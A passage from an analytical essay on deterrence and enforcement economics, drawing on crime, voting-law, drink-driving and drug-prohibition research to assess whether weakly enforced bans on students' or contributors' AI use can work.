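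The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little or nothing. He considers five studies of the threat of prison convincing. Two looked at young people reaching the age at which they face the heavier penalties of adult courts. Neither found a convincing fall in offending, although in one, young men noticed the change and raised their estimates of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average. A third study found no effect from longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more for a third offence, reduced arrests by about 20 percent among those with two strikes, but the prison costs probably far exceeded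 the benefit. A randomised trial with people who had not paid their court fines found a substantial effect from the threat of a short spell in jail that was imminent and close to certain.

Researchers give different explanations for why severe penalties deter weakly. Becker inferred that offenders like risk. Mark Kleiman, a public policy scholar, argued in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005) that many offenders are impulsive, give too little weight to the distant future, and gamble when they face a loss. Nagin points to the informal consequences of arrest. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of friends and family, and perhaps a job, whatever sentence a court later imposes.

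Nagin's explanation can be added to the model by supposing that exposure brings a loss of standing equivalent to a penalty of 500, regardless of the official penalty. A 1 percent chance of a penalty of 1,000 then has an expected loss of 15, while a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 100 has an expected loss of 60. A university that catches one cheat in ten and makes them rewrite the essay may therefore deter more students than one that catches one in a hundred and expels them. But Nagin stresses that certainty deters people only if the consequence is one they want to avoid.

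People also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules, and that the perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Kleiman argues that a threat can't deter people who don't notice it, and that offenders may miss even a large increase in enforcement.

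A rule-maker can benefit for a while if people overestimate the risk of getting caught, but experience tends to correct them. If 1 percent of violations are detected, a student who uses a chatbot on 20 assignments has an 82 percent chance of never getting caught. Most habitual violators will therefore learn that the risk is small, and they may tell their friends.

### When violators overwhelm enforcement

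So far, the model has used a fixed probability of punishment. In practice, that probability falls as violations increase, because an institution can handle only so many cases. Kleiman notes that offenders find safety in numbers, much as prey animals do, and calls this effect "swamping". Others call it enforcement congestion.

Suppose 1,000 people are subject to a rule. Each would gain 20 by breaking it, the penalty is 100, and officials can punish at most 50 people.

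| People breaking the rule | Chance of punishment for each | Expected penalty | Does breaking the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100 | No |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | No |
| 250 | 20% | 20 | Break-even |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | Yes |

If fewer than 250 people break the rule, each of them would do better to comply, so the number of violators falls towards zero. Above 250, people who comply would do better to break the rule, so the number climbs towards 1,000. The same rule, with the same budget and the same people, can therefore be stable with almost everyone complying or almost everyone violating it. This makes widespread violation poor evidence that a rule is unenforceable, since it may only mean that too many people broke the rule at the start.

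Increasing enforcement by too little gives the worst results. If officials triple their capacity to 150 punishments while everyone is violating the rule, the expected penalty rises to 15, which is still less than 20. Officials then punish three times as many people, and nobody stops. With a capacity above 200, the expected penalty exceeds 20 even if everyone breaks the rule, so people start to comply. The number of punishments then falls, and officials can return to a capacity of 50.

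Kleiman illustrated this with a car park where commuters ignore the time limit because a single ticket-writer can't keep up. He recommended a short period of near-certain tickets over a longer period of moderate risk, because people notice certainty sooner. A driver with a 10 percent chance of a ticket each day has only a 1 percent chance of getting one on both of two given days, so two tickets in a row are a strong sign that the risk has changed.

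An institution that can't afford more enforcement can concentrate the enforcement it has. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, imagines two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to lose only $7.50, so both violate. But suppose the enforcer announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al then complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so Bob complies too and the enforcer punishes nobody.

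The same method works in the larger example. Officials could begin by watching only 200 of the 1,000 people. Each of the 200 faces a 25 percent chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 25, so they stop breaking the rule. Officials can then use the same 50 punishments to deter the next 200, and after five rounds everyone complies. Picking people in an arbitrary order is selective enforcement, but a law school could avoid much of the unfairness by ranking violations instead of students, for instance by announcing that it will pursue every invented citation before anything else.

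Concentrating enforcement works only if people hear about it and officials can find the violators. Kleiman's model fits a volunteer software project that receives more machine-written code than its reviewers can handle, but not AI brainstorming at home, where the obstacle to enforcement is a lack of evidence. The outcome is also less clear-cut when some people gain more than others from breaking the rule, because some will stop early and others will hold out.

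### What a rule conveys

Expressive effects work mainly through social norms, and they need no penalty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of smoking in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law*. American laws and norms on smoking changed together, and smoking, which once made people look like winners, now makes them look like losers. Such effects are hard to measure because nobody can easily tell how much of the decline in smoking came from the laws and how much from the change in norms.

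According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, another legal scholar, Richard McAdams, argues that law can influence people without threatening them, by helping them coordinate and by signalling information and beliefs. For example, a one-way sign helps drivers coordinate. Even without fines, they have good reason to obey it, because they expect others to obey it and don't want to meet them head-on. McAdams and Janice Nadler argue in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008) that this effect requires neither sanctions nor a belief that the law is legitimate. It does require that people share an interest in coordinating.

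Most people who want to break an AI ban don't need to coordinate with others. A student who secretly uses a chatbot gains whether or not other students do the same, so coordination gives the student no reason to stop. Coordination could help more with a disclosure rule, because contributors to a software project who are willing to disclose AI use benefit from a standard label that reviewers will recognise.

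A rule can also change behaviour by giving people information. People may infer from a smoking ban that smoke is more dangerous than they had thought, and from any rule that others disapprove of the conduct. This works only if they believe the rule-maker knows something they don't. A law school's ban might persuade students that AI weakens legal reasoning, but probably not if they think their professors have never used it.

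A rule can also make people readier to criticise violators, because it gives them a standard to point to. Nadler (2017) argues that law's expressive effect comes less from changing individuals' attitudes than from changing a group's values and norms, which then influence its members. If so, an unenforced rule may change behaviour more in a close-knit software project than in a large university.

Scholars dispute how much compliance comes from such effects. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, Rasmusen (2015) reviewed McAdams's book and a more sceptical one by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. He concluded that coercion seems to dominate, although a considerable part of law serves other purposes, including coordination and information.

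### Tests on voting laws

Much of the early evidence for expressive effects was anecdotal. In one example, dog owners in Berkeley began to clean up after their dogs when the city required it, although the city hardly enforced the law. The economist Patricia Funk objected in *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (2004) that nobody had checked whether Berkeley's streets were already getting cleaner before the law, or whether San Francisco's had improved without one.

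Funk found a better test in Switzerland. In 1951, five of its cantons (member states) legally required people to vote and had a token fine for not voting, usually one franc (less than a dollar). Four later abolished the duty, at different times. Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across the cantons from 1951 to 1999, allowing for lasting differences between cantons, nationwide changes, and factors such as age and unemployment. Abolishing the duty reduced turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

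A fine of one franc seems too small to explain this. Funk tested that by looking at postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polls, a benefit worth much more than a franc. Postal voting had no significant effect on turnout, so she concluded that people had responded mainly to the duty itself.

The size of the drop varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau and by roughly 5 to 11 in St. Gallen and Thurgau, while Zurich had no detectable fall. In St. Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before the duty to vote ended. When Funk allowed each canton to have its own trend, only Aargau still showed a clear effect, although the trends left little variation from which to estimate one. Funk acknowledged that four changes in the law are a small sample. The fines may also have mattered more than their size suggests, because the annual bill reminded people of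 their duty and the officials who collected it knew who had stayed at home.

Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten, and Funk suggests that non-voters there may have come to see it as a price. Someone who has paid a substantial fine may feel they owe nothing more. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, a larger fine added 5 to the expected penalty but removed the whole norm cost of 20. The share of people deterred would fall from 45 percent to 30 percent. Funk considered the evidence for this effect speculative because nearly all the variation in fine size came from one canton.

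By contrast, an older Swiss comparison suggests that a duty to vote may have little effect without a penalty. *The Participation Gap* (Hangartner and Schmid, 2010) examines two cantons that introduced such a duty in the 1920s. Vaud fined non-voters two francs, more than an hour's wage for a metalworker, and had the local police collect the fine. Average turnout there doubled, while it rose much less in other cantons. Ticino set no penalty, and its duty had no detectable effect, even though the canton's voters had approved it in a referendum. Unlike Funk's study, this one directly tests a duty without any penalty, but it relies on a single canton for each kind of law.

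International data suggest that unenforced duties change behaviour, though less than enforced ones. Kostelka, Singh and Blais (2024), in *Is compulsory voting a solution to low and declining turnout?*, examined more than 1,400 elections in 116 countries between 1945 and 2017. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 7.5 to 10 percentage points without enforced penalties and by 14.5 to 18.5 with them. The size of the fine made no detectable difference, which fits the research on the certainty and severity of punishment. In the Indian state of Karnataka, a 2015 law that made voting compulsory without any penalty raised turnout in village elections by 6.5 to 14 points, according to the University of Georgia's *'Toothless' compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*.

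The effect of an unenforced duty to vote may not last, though. Kostelka and colleagues found that unenforced duties did not stop the long decline in turnout across much of the democratic world, while enforced ones did. When Greece and Cyprus stopped enforcing their voting laws, turnout hardly changed at first, but between the 1990s and 2017 it fell by almost 20 percentage points in Greek legislative elections and by 26 in Cypriot ones. Citizens may have needed time to realise that the penalties had gone.

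Voting is also an unusually favourable case for expressive effects. It takes little time, neighbours can see who turns up, and many people already regard it as a duty, whereas using a chatbot is private and can save hours of work. Funk found the largest effect in Aargau, where about 80 percent of people voted before the change, compared with 40 to 50 percent in the other three cantons. A rule's message may therefore mostly reinforce a norm people already hold, so a ban on AI is more likely to have an expressive effect among programmers who already distrust machine-written code than among students who use chatbots every day.

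### Following other people

People also copy one another for reasons unrelated to punishment. The sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling developed models of this in the 1970s. In Granovetter's version, each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must do something before that person joins in. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists jaywalking and traffic signals among the applications of Schelling's version.

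Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person does it too. Suppose the behaviour is breaking a rule. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks it regardless of anyone else, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to break it. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 break the rule.

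Now suppose that a mild penalty or a slight sense of guilt raises everyone's threshold by one. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody starts breaking the rule. Even if all 100 people were already breaking it, they would stop one after another. The person whose threshold is now 100 sees only 99 others and stops, which leaves the next person one short, and so on. A small change in each person's attitude has reduced violations from 100 to zero.

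The example is deliberately neat, and small changes to the group can change its outcome. If someone who breaks every rule joined, the whole chain would start again. Gaps between people's thresholds make a chain less likely to reach everyone. In the original group, for example, if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would break the rule.

Macy and Evtushenko use the example to show that a group's behaviour can be a poor guide to what its members want. A group much keener to act together may do nothing because everyone is waiting for someone else to start. Similarly, in a class where everybody uses AI against the rules, most students may prefer that nobody did. Sunstein sees this kind of problem among Australian teenagers, whose friends have mostly stayed on social media despite a legal age limit.

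Threshold effects depend on how much rule-breaking people see, or think they see. This supports Kotsko's wish that AI users should hide, because other students are less likely to copy violations they cannot see. But rumours and statistics can make cheating seem common even when it is hidden. For example, a student who reads how many others use AI in coursework may mistake permitted use for cheating.

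### When a rule backfires

The same processes can make a weakly enforced rule worse than useless. If people see others break it openly without consequence, they learn that the institution isn't serious about enforcing it. *The Contagion of Unethical Behavior and Social Learning* describes an experiment in which people decide whether to take money dishonestly. Each person receives a private clue about whether punishment is likely and can see what earlier people chose. In theory, two earlier thefts can be enough to outweigh a person's own clue. Suppose that each clue is right 70 percent of the time and the first two people take the money. A rational third person should then take it too, even if their own clue suggests that punishment is likely, because the combined evidence still favours the first two people's choice by 70 to 30.

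*Expressive Enforcement*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that officials convey much of a law's message through how they enforce it. When a professor bans AI tools and then praises an obviously machine-written essay, students learn more about the ban from the praise than from the syllabus.

*Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) presents a mathematical model in which laws and social norms influence each other. In the model, a law that conflicts with a deeply rooted norm can fail to change people's values and even push them further from the values the law was meant to promote. The model shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

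Prohibiting something can even make it more attractive. Psychologists call the urge to recover a freedom that someone has tried to take away *reactance*. In the model, reactance makes the norm cost negative. If breaking the rule brought a thrill or the admiration of friends worth 10, the total cost in the first example would be 15 instead of 45. The rule would still deter 15 percent of people because of the expected penalty and the trouble of hiding, but without those two it would increase violations.

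These dangers are greatest when violations are visible and people resent the rule. An institution can do little about violations it never discovers, but these are also the least likely to convince other people that the rule won't be enforced. It can do more about visible violations, and a small, prompt response to each may protect the rule better than an occasional severe punishment.

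## What murder and drink-driving laws show

American police cleared 66.5 percent of murders in 2025, up from around 50 percent in 2021 and 2022, according to an analysis of monthly FBI data in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (Asher, 2026). Police clear a case by arresting and charging someone, or by identifying a culprit they cannot arrest, for example because the person has died. Courts acquit some defendants, so fewer than two-thirds of murders end in a conviction. The clearance rate rose partly because murders fell while the number police solved stayed roughly steady.

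Murder clearance rates differ widely between countries. German police regularly report clearing more than 90 percent of murders and manslaughters, although their figures include attempts, whose victims can often name the attacker. In Brazil, the research institute Sou da Paz has found that prosecutors bring charges in fewer than half of killings.

Some murderers escape even in Germany, which supports Kotsko's point that a good law need not stop every violation. But the comparison with murder doesn't support a rule whose makers can detect hardly any violations. An American murderer has about a two in three chance of being identified, while a student who asks a chatbot for an essay topic at home has almost no chance.

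Theft is a better example for Kotsko's side. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 17.4 percent of reported property crimes, compared with 47.4 percent of violent crimes. Many thefts go unreported, so the true clearance rate is even lower. Yet few people think theft law is pointless, which suggests that a rule can be useful at detection rates far below those for murder.

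### Why police can solve murders

A murder usually leaves a body, or at least a missing person, so police know something has happened. Murder law works badly when a killing leaves no obvious sign. The English doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 patients over more than two decades, according to a public inquiry. The deaths looked natural, Shipman signed many of the death certificates, and for years nobody investigated. Killings like these don't lower the clearance rate, because police don't count murders they don't know about.

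A murder victim cannot report the crime, but relatives and friends do, and they can often tell police where to look. In the FBI's incident data for 2025, which cover a slightly wider category than murder, relatives or acquaintances killed 52 percent of homicide victims and strangers killed 18 percent. The rest include cases in which police did not know the relationship. Detectives therefore often start with a short list of suspects.

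Police can also investigate each murder thoroughly because murder is rare. *Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (Remrey and Smith, 2026) estimates that the United States had 17,420 homicides and 6.2 million property offences in 2024, or about 358 property offences for every homicide. The country has roughly 700,000 police officers, about 40 per homicide. If murder were as common as theft, detectives would face the congestion that Kleiman describes.

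Finally, almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong. Most people would never commit it, and many who know something about a killing are willing to help the police. Witnesses are less willing to help if they fear the killer or distrust the police.

AI-written homework has almost none of these advantages. The essay may contain no sign of a violation, no victim comes forward, and the instructor has many other essays to read. Many students use chatbots, and a student who knows about a friend's cheating may see nothing wrong with it.

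### When there are more police, or none

Research on the size of police forces suggests that near-universal disapproval is not enough to keep murder rare without police. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that each additional American police officer prevents about 0.1 homicides. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports the result as one homicide prevented per year for every 10 to 17 officers hired. Simply comparing cities would be misleading, because cities often hire officers when crime is rising, so the researchers relied partly on federal grants that paid for extra officers.

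Larger forces also made fewer arrests for serious crimes. If they had prevented murders mainly by locking up dangerous people, those arrests should have risen, so the drop suggests deterrence. But larger forces made more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession, disproportionately of Black Americans. The reduction in homicides was also twice as large for Black victims, relative to population.

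Police strikes show what happens when enforcement nearly disappears. Brazil's constitution forbids strikes by the military police, who patrol the streets. In February 2017, officers in the state of Espírito Santo got around the ban by having their wives, mothers and daughters block the barracks gates. The stoppage was total for nine days. Violent deaths rose from an average of 4 a day to 18, according to Souza's *Segurança pública num país violento* (2017). Looters raided shops, buses stopped running and children missed school.

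*Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso, 2025) gives three different death tolls for the 22-day strike: 210 from prosecutors, 215 from a police union and 224 from the state security department. All three average about ten deaths a day, so the figure of 18 probably describes the worst days. Ten a day is still more than twice the normal rate. The news site Congresso em Foco reported that the union had counted at least 144 violent deaths by mid-February, compared with 122 in all of February 2016.

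Espírito Santo was an extreme case, but homicides also rose during other Brazilian military police strikes. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) compared daily homicides in states with and without strikes from 2000 to 2019. During 29 strikes by the military police, homicides were 45 percent above average. They had not been rising beforehand, and road deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not increase, so the strikes probably caused the rise. The 194 strikes by the civil police, who investigate crimes, had no significant effect on homicides.

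The clearance rate therefore measures only part of what police do about murder. An officer on the corner can discourage a shooting that night, whether or not a detective would have solved it. But Mancha's result doesn't show that detectives are useless, because a killer who expects the investigation to resume in a few weeks has little reason to take advantage of a detectives' strike.

Strikes are also an unreliable guide to ordinary policing. Much of the killing came from gangs that took advantage of the lack of patrols to attack their rivals. Mancha's study of a 2020 strike in Fortaleza, the capital of the state of Ceará, found that suspected gang members accounted for about 70 percent of the extra deaths in districts where gangs were fighting for control. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, estimates that the same strike cut the police presence in Ceará by roughly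 half and raised homicides by 110 to 250 percent, depending on the statistical method. A peaceful country might see a much smaller increase. Aziani also cites research on strikes in eleven American cities in the 1960s and 1970s that found no effect on theft and similar crimes. A sudden stoppage that everyone hears about may also affect people differently from a gradual cut of the same size.

Even in Espírito Santo, almost all of the state's roughly four million people killed no one during the police strike. Their own morals, or their fear of retaliation, were enough to restrain them. Enforcement mattered for a small minority, who doubled the number of deaths when the police were absent. A two-week police strike in Finland in 1976 had a similar but milder effect on driving. Average speeds hardly changed, but serious speeding rose sharply.

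An AI rule could depend on enforcement in the same way. If most members of a software project would follow a ban anyway, the maintainers only need to deter the few who wouldn't. In a class where most students would use a chatbot if they could get away with it, compliance depends much more on enforcement.

### How drink-driving became detectable

Drink-driving is more like AI misuse than murder is. It is common, a driver over the limit often looks like any other driver, and most drunk trips end without an accident. Two generations ago, many people saw little wrong with it.

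Britain punished drunk drivers long before it could measure drunkenness reliably. Prosecutors had to prove that a driver was unfit to drive, often with a police doctor's account of how the suspect walked a line. Jurors who sometimes drove home from the pub themselves were reluctant to convict. The Road Safety Act 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, however well the person was driving. It also let police demand a roadside breath test after an accident or a traffic offence, or if they suspected a driver had been drinking.

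Parliament had replaced a judgement about someone's behaviour with a measurement. The new rule was cruder, because some people drive dangerously below the limit and others may drive safely just above it. But it was far easier to prove that a driver had broken it.

The government credited the Act with 1,152 fewer deaths in its first year. The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when drinking is most common, fell by about two-thirds at first. Within a few years much of the improvement had gone. Ross argued that drivers had overestimated their chance of being tested and then learned from experience that it was low.

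The Australian state of New South Wales dealt with this problem by testing far more people. From December 1982, its police could stop and test any driver without suspicion. They carried out about a million tests in the first year, roughly one for every three licensed drivers. Road deaths fell from 1,253 in 1982 to 966 in 1983. Deaths also fell in the rest of Australia, though by less, so random testing cannot explain the whole drop. A 2009 review by Alena Erke and colleagues combined many studies of checkpoints and found that checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by at least 17 percent.

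A breath test catches nearly every driver over the limit who takes one, so its control depth, in the terms of the Dutch Table of Eleven, is close to 100 percent. Police can therefore catch more of these drivers by testing more people, and they can confirm a breathalyser result with a second, more accurate test. Instructors have no test as good, because AI detection software gives a probability that no physical test can confirm.

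Random testing still catches only a small share of drunk trips. Suppose a driver is over the limit on one trip in twenty and police test them at random once every three years. That driver would fail a test once every 60 years on average. Police catch more drunk drivers by testing at night and near bars, but the risk of being caught on any one trip remains low. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated that there is about one arrest for every hundred drunk trips that adults report.

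Checkpoints work at such low rates partly because people can see them. A sober driver who passes one learns that the police are testing, and may tell friends. Detection is also much more likely for the trips that do the most harm, because a drunk driver who crashes is often still at the scene when the police arrive, with alcohol still in their blood. Similarly, lawyers who file invented citations leave evidence in the court record.

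Attitudes changed along with enforcement. In 1979, about half of British male drivers admitted to drink-driving every week. By 2014, 92 percent of people in a government survey said they would be ashamed to do it. Deaths from drink-driving in Britain fell from about 1,640 in 1979 to 230 in 2012, partly because cars and roads became safer.

This history gives Kotsko's hope some support, since drink-driving was once common and did become shameful. But the change took decades, during which the state tested drivers, disqualified offenders and paid for advertisements showing the dead and injured. Nobody knows how much the law would have achieved without these measures. A classroom ban that relies on shame alone lacks this enforcement and publicity.

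### Gravity and detectability

The "false equivalence" reply from Taggart's pro-regulation speaker is about how bad the conduct is, but the dispute is about whether anyone can enforce the rule. Drink-driving laws also show that a prohibition can be justified without direct harm. Most drunk trips injure nobody, but the law forbids them because of the risk.

Gravity and detectability affect the case for enforcement in different ways. Spending on enforcement is worthwhile if

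*n* × *H* > *C*

where *C* is the cost, *n* is the number of violations the spending prevents and *H* is the harm that each would have done. A graver wrong has a higher *H*, so it is worth spending more to prevent. When violations are easier to detect, the same spending usually prevents more of them, so *n* is higher.

For murder, both are high. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that a police officer prevents between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, according to Penn Today. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, and assuming for illustration that an officer costs $150,000 a year, the officer's effect on homicide alone is worth roughly five to nine times the cost. This leaves out other crimes prevented and the harm that minor arrests do.

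Suppose each AI-written assignment does $100 of harm through lost learning and unfair grades. A university that spends $10,000 on supervised exams and prevents 500 violations prevents $50,000 of harm. If it spends the same amount on policing essays written at home and prevents only 20 violations, it prevents $2,000 of harm, far less than it spent. If each violation did $1,000 of harm instead, even the second programme would be worthwhile. Enforcement that detects few violations can therefore be worthwhile if each violation is serious enough, but not if it prevents none.

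| Conduct | Gravity | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Extreme | High in most cases |
| Drink-driving | Serious risk, though most trips harm nobody | Low on an ordinary trip, high at a checkpoint or after a crash |
| AI-written homework | Low to moderate | Low at home, high if students write under supervision |
| Making an AI sexual image of a real person | Serious | Low if the maker keeps it private |
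| Sharing such an image | Very serious | Often high, although the sender may be anonymous |

AI-written homework is a minor wrong that is hard to detect at home, so a university has little reason to spend heavily on catching it there. Like Parliament in 1967, it can redefine the offence as something it can observe, for example by requiring students to write the essay in a supervised room.

AI-made sexual images of real people are far more serious, and sharing them has several of the features that make murder enforceable. The image is evidence that something happened, most people condemn it, and the victim, unlike a murder victim, can complain. If a student sends one round a school, classmates can often say where it came from. An anonymous account abroad is harder to trace, but the harm justifies much more effort than a suspicious essay does. If someone makes an image at home and shows it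 to nobody, police will probably learn of it only if it leaks or if they search the person's devices for another reason.

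## What drug and alcohol prohibition show

Drug prohibition never ended the drug trade, as opponents of AI bans point out, but it may still have reduced drug use. A ban can halve demand and still leave smugglers in business. Judging a prohibition requires knowing whether it reduced use, what harms it added, and whether those harms came from gaps in enforcement or from enforcement itself. Stricter enforcement might cure the first kind of harm but would worsen the second.

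### American alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US constitution banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol, though not drinking or possession. Bootleggers didn't report their sales, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered within several years to 60 or 70 percent. Drinking stayed at about the same level immediately after repeal.

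Later research attributes less of the fall to the ban. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) report that deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate had started falling in 1908 and had almost reached its low by 1919, before the constitutional ban took effect. State bans explain little of the earlier fall, because they mostly covered thinly populated states and many let residents import alcohol. Allowing for other influences, Dills and Miron conclude that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) had found that Prohibition had an even weaker effect on drinking and may have increased it.

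Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, think Prohibition's effect on drinking was large. They cite estimates that alcohol cost at least five times as much during Prohibition. In 1934, the first year after repeal, consumption per person was 37 percent of its 1910 peak, and it did not pass that peak until the 1970s. The Great Depression explains part of the shortfall, and the 1934 figure probably leaves out liquor that bootleggers were still selling.

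Prohibition also led to poisonings. Bootleggers sold badly distilled spirits and methanol, a toxic alcohol, and redistilled industrial alcohol for drinking. In the mid-1920s, the federal government responded by requiring high levels of methanol in industrial alcohol, knowing that redistilling could hardly remove it. Jacks and colleagues compared cities that allowed alcohol sales again at different times in the 1930s. Legal sales cut deaths from accidents other than car crashes by 11.6 percent, or about 3,277 urban deaths a year, which they attribute to fewer poisonings. Bootleggers could sell bad liquor because enforcement was incomplete, but the methanol requirement was itself an enforcement measure, and it made evasion deadlier.

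Repeal also caused deaths. The same economists found in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021) that repeal raised infant mortality by 4.0 percent in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7 percent in neighbouring counties that didn't, adding almost 27,000 infant deaths in total. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* found that people born in the 1930s in states that allowed alcohol had 3.3 percent higher mortality between 1990 and 2004 than those born in dry states.

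Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal probably harmed public health in the short run, even though poisonings fell. This finding doesn't prove that Prohibition was worth having, because a full accounting would also include gang violence, the cost of policing and the pleasure people take in drinking. But it does make Prohibition a poor example of a rule that achieved nothing because people broke it.

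### Enforcement as a tax on drug sellers

Modern drug bans aim to reduce use mainly by making drugs expensive and hard to find. Reuter and Kleiman's 1986 theory of "risks and prices" holds that dealers pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. If police seize a third of all shipments, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they expect to sell, and the price has to cover the loss. Dealers also demand pay for danger, as miners and deep-sea divers do. If a dealer has a 50 percent chance of a prison term that he would accept only for $500,000, he needs an extra $250,000 to make dealing worthwhile.

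Prohibition makes cocaine far more expensive than it would otherwise be. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) breaks down the price of cocaine in the United States in 1990. The drug itself, bought wholesale in Colombia, accounted for 1 percent. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent, and compensation for the risk of violence 33 percent. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smugglers charged about $13,500 for a kilogram of cocaine.

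The price of cocaine in the United States fell as enforcement got tougher, although tougher enforcement should have raised it further. A seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, but the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, was only a quarter as high. On the 1990 cost figures, a fivefold rise in prison risk should by itself have nearly doubled the price. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, although the studies are few and have serious weaknesses.

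One reason is that police seldom find out about a particular sale. The buyer and seller both want it to happen, so nobody reports it, and Reuter and Kleiman noted that few final purchases take place in public. Drug use is even harder to police. In 2016, Oregon police made about 23,130 arrests for possession, a number equal to 7 percent of the residents with a drug addiction, according to OPB's *A Portland State University study upends assumptions about Measure 110 impacts* (2024). If each resident with an addiction used drugs once a day, police made about one arrest for every 5,000 days of use.

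Sellers are also easy to replace. Jailing a burglar prevents the burglaries that person would have committed, but when police jail a dealer, someone else can earn money by supplying the same customers. An established market has plenty of recruits, including people leaving prison with a drug conviction and few chances of other work. Traffickers can also replace seized drugs, and losing a kilogram abroad costs them little because most of the retail price is added later. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street. If better border control raises the import price by half and dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5 percent. Some price data suggest that dealers raise prices in proportion instead, so the effect may be larger.

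Enforcing drug prohibition also causes harm. When enforcement raises prices and purchases fall by a smaller percentage, users spend more on drugs in total, and some of them steal to pay for it. For example, if the price rises by 10 percent and purchases fall by 5 percent, dealers' revenue grows by 4.5 percent. Destroying drug crops abroad can do more damage. Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, argues that it often fails to bankrupt insurgents and drives farmers closer to them.

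Caulkins and Reuter conclude that modest enforcement may produce most of the benefits of prohibition, and that intense enforcement against an established market may add little. This counts against the claim that a ban with patchy enforcement is pointless. It also means that harsher penalties for breaking a ban that people often evade may be expensive and achieve very little.

### Small markets and scarce ingredients

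Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement works better before a drug becomes popular. Buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other in a small market, and there are too few dealers to overwhelm the police. In most models, a market keeps growing by itself once it reaches only a tenth or a fifth of its eventual size. Enforcement may have kept drugs such as PCP and GHB rare, but this is hard to test because nobody knows how popular they would otherwise have become. Shrinking a mass market is much harder. The last clear national example Caulkins and Reuter offer is the suppression of opium in 1950s China, which relied on coercion that no democracy would accept.

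Fentanyl may be a recent exception. Annual US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Caulkins and five colleagues suggest that a supply disruption, possibly tied to Chinese government action, caused much of the fall. Deaths also fell in Canada. Mexican cartels produce most of the fentanyl sold in the United States and domestic criminals produce most of Canada's, but both buy ingredients from China. Complaints of shortages on Reddit rose at about the same time.

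Factors other than supply may have contributed. According to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026), the street price did not rise, which suggests that demand fell too. Many users had died, fewer young people were starting, and health workers had distributed naloxone, which reverses overdoses. However, purity also fell in 2024, so buyers got less fentanyl for the same money. If the supply explanation is right, traffickers may need years to replace a scarce ingredient, even though they can replace a dealer in a day. Caulkins calls it "a puzzle" that they haven't found another source.

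### Whether bans make drugs stronger

Opponents of prohibition often claim that it favours more potent products, which they call the "iron law of prohibition". The risk of smuggling a package depends more on its size than on the drug's strength, so smugglers earn more from a compact drug. Suppose the risk of getting a kilogram past the police costs a smuggler $10,000. That adds 50 cents to each dose if the kilogram contains 20,000 doses, but only one cent if it contains a million.

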